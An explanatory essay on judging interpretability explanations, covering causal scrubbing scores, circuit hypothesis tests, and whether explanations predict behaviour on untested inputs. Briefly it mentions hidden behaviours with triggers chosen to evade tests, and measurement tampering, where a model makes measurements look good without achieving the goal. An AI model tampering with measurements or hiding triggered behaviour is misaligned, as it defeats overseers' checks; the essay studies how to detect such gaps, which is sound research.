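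Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical case, which would give up some of the certainty that distinguishes a proof from an average obtained by causal scrubbing. Their models had one layer of attention and no MLPs, they couldn't significantly shorten one part of the proof, and the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights. They call their evidence that understanding shortens proofs preliminary. For now, the method is more useful for illustrating a combined measure of accuracy and simplicity than for judging explanations of large models.

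### Testing whether a circuit has spare parts

Statistical tests are cheaper than proofs and work on larger models. Shi and colleagues developed three for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024):

- The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- The independence test removes the circuit and asks whether the performance of what remains is still related to that of the full model. If it is, the circuit didn't contain everything relevant to the task.
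- The minimality test asks whether the circuit contains connections that it doesn't need. It adds random connections to the circuit, and compares the effect of removing one of the original connections with the effect of removing a random one.

The minimality test is the most directly relevant to coarseness. As with ACDC, removing a connection merges all the inputs into one class, so the test checks whether a hypothesis that is coarser in values would perform just as well.

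In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits and found that the Python circuit mentioned earlier passed the minimality test. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A score for the original circuit alone would not have revealed that so many connections were unnecessary.

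A circuit with no unnecessary parts can still be missing parts it needs. The Python circuit passed the test for unnecessary parts even though its predictions diverged widely from the full model's on the worst inputs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

A circuit can look equivalent to the full model because its errors on different inputs cancel out. For example, it may favour the right answer more than the full model does on one input and less on another.

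A circuit can also pass the minimality test because there is too little data. The test assumes that a connection matters unless there is enough evidence against it, so an unnecessary connection may go undetected when there are few inputs. This is more likely when many connections are tested, because the researcher has to require stronger evidence against each one to avoid false alarms. For example, the common Bonferroni correction lowers a 5% threshold for a circuit with 100 connections to 0.05% for each connection. The number of inputs therefore belongs in the report alongside the test result.

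### Setting the standard by the task

A second number doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a more specific claim. To settle this, one of causal scrubbing's authors suggested, in a comment under Redwood Research's main post, using the scrubbed score to search for explanations, then judging them by whether they help with a separate task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling two mechanisms apart. He compared this to training language models to predict text but judging them largely by what they can write.

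The right coarseness depends on the task. The hypothesis that the 0-to-7 model represents only which half of the range the output is in scores 76.2% whatever the task. It always predicts correctly whether the output will exceed 3, but a guess at the exact output based on it will be right one time in four.

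## What the score says about inputs that were not tested

People often want to explain a network so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs. Redwood Research hoped that improved versions of causal scrubbing could help settle arguments about whether a model's internals imply that it will behave badly. These arguments include cases where random sampling is unlikely to catch the failures because they are very rare or happen only outside the training distribution. For this to work, a score from one set of inputs has to be evidence about others.

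### From a score to a prediction

Suppose a researcher has tested the "exceeds 3" hypothesis on the six items P to U, and wants to predict that the model will also get (9, 0, 2, true) right. No tested item has a first number of 9, so the prediction needs four premises:

- The hypothesis is right about the tested items. For example, all that matters about A's activation is whether z₁ exceeds 3.
- The new item fits into the existing classes. At A it joins P and Q, because 9 exceeds 3.
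- The model uses the same mechanism on the new item, so A outputs the same value for 9 as for 5 and 8.
- The parts of the model that the hypothesis leaves out stay harmless. Here, D has to keep ignoring C.

If all of them hold, the model will give "true" a probability of 90%, which is correct for this item. By the same reasoning, the model would make a mistake on (1, 2, 5, true).

A high score supports only the premise about the tested items. The feature's definition determines which class 9 belongs to, and the other two premises concern activations that the program never computes. Swaps go slightly beyond the dataset because one run can mix numbers from several items, as when A ran on (0, 6, 7), so the score is some evidence about new combinations of numbers from the dataset. But A never receives 9 as its first number unless an item in the dataset starts with 9.

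Removing one item from the dataset can hide a problem. In an earlier variation, D gave "true" a probability of 90% only if C's output was also below 8, and the swaps revealed this dependence on C because the third number in S is 9. Without S, every third number is 7 or less, so no swap can make C output 8 or 9. The scrubbed loss then equals the intact loss of 0.11, and the hypothesis scores 100%. But on the new item (9, 0, 8, true), the model gives the correct label a probability of only 10%, for a loss of 2.30.

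In the comments under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's authors regretted having presented it as a test of hypotheses. The author now preferred to think of it as deriving one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which a researcher can then check. The prediction is that the permitted swaps won't change the average output over one dataset. On this view, a false hypothesis sometimes passes because a true prediction can follow from it.

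### Two models with the same score

A mechanism can also change outside the tested range. Suppose two models each have a single component that computes the output. It outputs x in one model and min(x, 7), the smaller of x and 7, in the other. The two components have identical activations on the tested inputs, 0 to 7, so every swap has the same effect in both models, and every hypothesis gets the same score for both.

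On the inputs 8 to 15, the first model is still always right, but the second always outputs 7. Its errors run from 1 to 8, so its mean squared error is

(1² + 2² + … + 8²) / 8 = 204 / 8 = 25.5.

For comparison, shuffling the labels on 0 to 7 gave a loss of 10.5.

Dividing the second model into smaller components wouldn't reveal the difference. The function min(x, 7) equals x − max(0, x − 7), and a common type of artificial neuron computes the second term, which is zero up to a threshold and rises after it. On inputs from 0 to 7 this neuron always outputs 0, so causal scrubbing can only replace 0 with 0. Calling the neuron unimportant therefore doesn't lower the score, whatever the neuron does to larger numbers. Someone who read the neuron's weights could find the threshold without running the model, but causal scrubbing uses only activations.

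*Practical Pitfalls* has a similar case. Its program for comparing two digits checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, while the hypothesis is that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The post used digits from 1 to 9, on which the two checks always agree. A commenter pointed out that they agree only if both numbers have the same sign. For instance, 2 is greater than −3, but 1/2 is not less than −1/3. If the inputs could be any nonzero integer from −9 to 9, the checks would disagree on every pair with mixed signs, which is half of all pairs.

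The post concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it." If outputs must lie between 0 and 15, the most malicious model compatible with the 0-to-7 tests outputs x for inputs up to 7 and 0 for larger inputs. Its mean squared error on inputs 8 to 15 is 137.5.

More specific hypotheses rule out more implementations, which is one reason the post recommends precise claims about individual activations. But a neuron that is silent on inputs 0 to 7 could be active on others, and even a correct claim about every activation on 0 to 7 would not rule that out. The worst case is the right standard if someone may have hidden a behavior in the model, because that person would choose a trigger that the tests miss. For networks trained in the ordinary way, this standard seems too strict, since no finite set of tests could meet it. How much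 to worry about those networks depends on how they behave on new inputs.

### Rare failures behind a good average

Even on the tested inputs, a good score doesn't mean the hypothesis is right about each one. If scrubbing raises the average loss by 0.01, the whole increase could come from one input in a thousand whose loss rises by 10. With log loss, an increase of 10 divides the probability of the correct label by about 22,000. On the parenthesis classifier's scale, where shuffled labels have a loss of 4.30, this hypothesis would still score 99.8%.

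A random sample may contain none of these inputs. The parenthesis experiments used samples of 2,000. A sample of that size has a 14% chance of including no failures if they affect one input in 1,000, and an 82% chance if they affect one in 10,000.

The average also depends on how common each type of input is. Suppose the explanation fails on one in a thousand inputs during testing but one in ten once people start using the model. The average increase in loss then rises from 0.01 to 1, and the score falls from 99.8% to about 77% against the same baseline, even though every input was in the original dataset.

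A researcher can put a limit on this effect. Let p(x) be an input's share of the tested data, q(x) its share of the new data and Δ(x) the amount by which scrubbing raises the loss on it, with replacements still coming from the original dataset. If Δ(x) is never negative and no input becomes more than k times as common, then

Σ q(x)Δ(x) ≤ k × Σ p(x)Δ(x).

In the example, k is 100 and the average increase equals the limit. The limit doesn't apply to an untested input, because its share has grown from zero and no finite k is large enough. It also fails if swaps lower the loss on some inputs, since those decreases can offset increases on others.

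Published circuits do have gaps between their average and worst cases, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

### Coarse features reach more inputs

A hypothesis is useful for prediction only if its features assign new inputs to classes that the researcher has tested. Coarser features usually do this for more inputs, but they fit the tested ones less well. The scores in this table apply equally to the model that outputs x and the one that outputs min(x, 7):

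| Feature | Loss recovered on 0 to 7 | Inputs from 8 to 15 in a tested class |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Pair | 95.2% | 0 of 8 |
| Half (is it greater than 3?) | 76.2% | 8 of 8 |
| Even or odd | 4.8% | 8 of 8 |
| None | 0% | 8 of 8 |

Under the two features with the best scores, no new number falls in a tested class, because no tested number equals 9 or is paired with it. A researcher may still believe the component represents the exact number, and so expect it to output 9 when the input is 9. That could be a good guess, but the score doesn't support it, because under this hypothesis every swap replaced an activation with itself.

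The half covers all the new numbers, but using it lowers the score by 24 points. It correctly predicts that both models will output more than 3 for each new number, so the prediction doesn't show that one model will be wrong by as much as 8.

A new input in a tested class may also not be interchangeable with the old ones. When the inputs are 0 to 7, swapping the perfect model's outputs within each half gives a loss of 2.5. Replacing its outputs for 8 to 15 with its outputs for 4 to 7 gives a loss of 42.5 on those new inputs. The feature puts 15 in the same class as 4, but the model gives them different outputs.

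Researchers still want coarse features because they cover inputs that were not tested. In the parenthesis classifier experiment, the dataset contained 100,000 strings, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible strings of 40 parentheses. A hypothesis that listed individual strings would leave out almost all of the others, while the count and horizon tests assign every string to a class. But Redwood left the training data's trickier strings out of the experiment, so the 93% score is weak evidence about them, even though the same features classify them. The ideal feature for prediction groups as many inputs as possible without combining any that the model treats differently, and researchers can check for such differences only on inputs they have tried.

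### Whether unexplained noise stays harmless

Shlegeris's dispute with a commenter over noise, under *Practical Pitfalls*, was partly about how much an explanation has to cover to predict generalization. He gave the example of a researcher who wants to know why a model does well on validation data, to help predict whether it will do well on a particular new distribution. He argued that if interference inside the model adds what amounts to random noise to its outputs, understanding the noise won't help with that prediction. He thought the same of heuristics that don't affect average performance.

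The commenter imagined a hypothesis that only the sign of some activation matters. If that is true, doubling the activation should leave every output the same. If some outputs change, the network is using the activation's size and the hypothesis is wrong, even if the average loss stays the same. This effect of size might help or harm the model on a new distribution. A heuristic that barely helps on the tested inputs could be crucial on others, and a memorised circuit left over from training could add harmless noise on the tested inputs but ruin the model's answers on others.

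The commenter expected such cases to be fairly common, because a general solution needs many checks for exceptions, and most of them do nothing useful on a narrow dataset. A researcher who discarded everything with no net effect on the loss could therefore mistake a general solution for a narrow one. An incomplete explanation may make a model look less capable on new inputs than it is, or safer.

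For example, suppose an explanation leaves out a circuit that raises the loss by 1 on French questions and lowers it by 1 on Spanish questions. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the explanation still gets the average loss right. But if the model later receives only French questions, its loss will be 1 higher than the explanation predicts.

Shlegeris is right about noise that stays random. If an error of +1 or −1 is equally likely on every input, tested or new, knowing where it comes from won't improve a forecast of the average loss. But we can't tell from the tested inputs whether the noise will stay random. His argument is also weaker for heuristics, because a heuristic responds to some property of the input, and new inputs may have that property more often.

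Some evidence supports the commenter's concern about leftover circuits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to classify strings of parentheses. Some models temporarily relied on heuristics during training. The paper takes this to suggest that remnants of those heuristics still affect the finished models' answers on strings unlike the training data.

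### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires tracking which bracket is still open.

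The researchers then simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways:

- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They kept only the few directions that captured most of the variation in the queries and keys.
- They made each position attend only to its single best match.

Clustering is close to making a hypothesis coarser in values, since it treats all the activations in a cluster as interchangeable. But it replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, while causal scrubbing would use an activation from another input.

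A simplified version of the model with only four directions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on sequences whose arrangement of open and closed brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. A researcher who relied on either simplification would have expected the model to generalize worse than it did.

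The version that attended only to the best match differed from the original in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% of the brackets right. Researchers therefore can't correct for these gaps by always adjusting their expectations in the same direction.

Inputs with deeper nesting may not fit the existing classes. The second layer appears to use a bracket's depth to find the bracket that needs closing, and clusters built from sequences at most 10 deep are unlikely to include a suitable cluster for depth 15. But missing depths can't explain the gap on unfamiliar arrangements, because those were no deeper than the training data. There, the simplifications probably removed distinctions that matter only for the new sequences.

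Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The size of the gaps varied with the type of prediction. They suggest that gaps are largest when a model has to use one particular feature precisely, and smaller when several nearby clues all point to the answer.

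These experiments didn't use causal scrubbing, and its scores might be more or less reliable on new inputs. But they show that outputs can agree almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still have large disagreements on new ones.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

An explanation can still help with new inputs if researchers use it to check them one at a time. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used five tasks and changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as translating or rephrasing them.

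Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that researchers have already found on ordinary inputs. In the Mary-and-John task, one part of the activation encodes whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and copy that part of the activation.
2. Insert it into several other sentences that the model is known to answer correctly, each with its own names.
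3. Count how often the model then gives the name in the indicated position.

If the insertions usually work, the model has probably computed the position correctly on the new sentence, and its answer is more likely to be right. This test can be run without knowing the right answer.

The researchers compared this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the activation at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are five of their ten tests, with the best of their confidence measures for each:

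| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price questions in another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Mary-and-John sentences in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions with different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a distracting passage | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
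| Instruction-following with a rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. Success on ordinary inputs can be misleading. The probe scored 0.955 on price questions in their usual form, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 with a new currency format.

The method's advantage over confidence was largest where researchers understood the mechanism well. They knew only a small part of the mechanism for the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, and the advantage there was small. The method also needs a reliable way to read the answer from the model's output. A simpler version that compared the first few words scored only 0.624 on the price questions in a new format, about the same as confidence.

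These results are good evidence that a causal explanation can be useful on new inputs, but they don't justify inferring good behavior from a high score. Counterfactual simulation runs the model on each new input and measures whether the known mechanism is working there, which a score on old inputs can't show. The researcher must already have the input and run the model several extra times for each one. The method can flag a suspicious answer before anyone relies on it, but it can't certify in advance that the model will be safe on inputs nobody has seen.

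Huang and colleagues also looked at whether explanations with higher interchange intervention accuracy are better at predicting which answers will be correct. They were, up to a point, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So even a nearly perfect score on this stricter test doesn't show how useful an explanation will be for prediction.

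Researchers can sometimes predict new behavior without a causal explanation. In the study of 270 parenthesis classifiers, independently trained models fell into groups that followed different systematic rules on unfamiliar strings. A model's internal representations of ordinary strings predicted which rule it would follow, even when the rule didn't depend on the structures that predicted it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports a similar link in models that learned to form questions. Models with a hierarchical attention pattern on familiar sentences tended to generalize hierarchically to new ones.

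Causal scrubbing could correctly show that one of those structures is unimportant, and researchers might then discard a useful clue. But to find such a clue, they need to compare many models trained on the same task and see which internal patterns go with which behavior. They can't do this with only one large model, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that causal features are a safer guide in that case.

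### Judging explanations by what they help with

Shlegeris's view of the scores changed within a few months. In a comment under Redwood Research's main post, he wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He gave the results for the induction and parenthesis explanations as numbers like 20% and 50%, which don't match the published tables, and he didn't explain the difference.

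He was inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. With lower scores, he thought researchers had to treat their explanations as partially correct and work out how valuable a partially correct explanation is. He found it plausible that the existing explanations were good enough to use in AI safety, but also that they were "so wrong as to be basically useless". He couldn't determine which from the percentage alone, because the answer depends on what the missing part does in the situations where someone relies on the explanation.

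In the same comment, he proposed judging explanations by separate tasks. In a later review of the work, he still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. If no one can produce faithful explanations, he reasoned, measuring faithfulness isn't very important. Redwood had stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results, and he was glad that it had.

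The review recommends that people who work with model internals test their techniques on practical tasks, such as weak-to-strong generalization and detecting measurement tampering. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and has to do better than the weaker model. In measurement tampering, a model makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are meant to measure.

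Some replies were more positive about the method. The commenter who mentioned the modular addition test also listed checks on two solutions to a set of interpretability challenges, but agreed that the scores are often discouraging. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked whether researchers could still find the part of a model that does a task, and have it perform well in practice, without labelling what each component represents. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and that whether unlabelled circuits would work depends on the model's architecture and how small the circuit has to be. Like the circuits that ACDC finds, an unlabelled circuit includes no claim about features, so it might work well in practice and still give a person little basis for guessing what will happen on an unfamiliar input.

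If someone already knows how they will use an explanation, practical tasks are a better guide than the percentage because they measure the benefit directly. But these tasks also use particular inputs, so a technique that detects tampering in one collection of examples may fail in another, just as the probe failed when the currency format changed. Success at the task doesn't prove the explanation is right either, since the parenthesis classifiers' behavior could be predicted from structures that didn't cause it. A practical test is most informative when the researcher makes predictions first, then checks them on inputs that differ from those used to develop the explanation.

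One of the tasks that Shlegeris suggested, constructing inputs that fool the model, requires the researcher to use the explanation to choose a new input and then run the model on it. For the model that outputs min(x, 7), a researcher whose explanation includes the neuron with a threshold at 7 can predict that 8 is the first input the model will get wrong, and confirm it with a single run. The explanation that the model outputs x scores 100% on inputs 0 to 7 but gives the researcher no reason to try 8.
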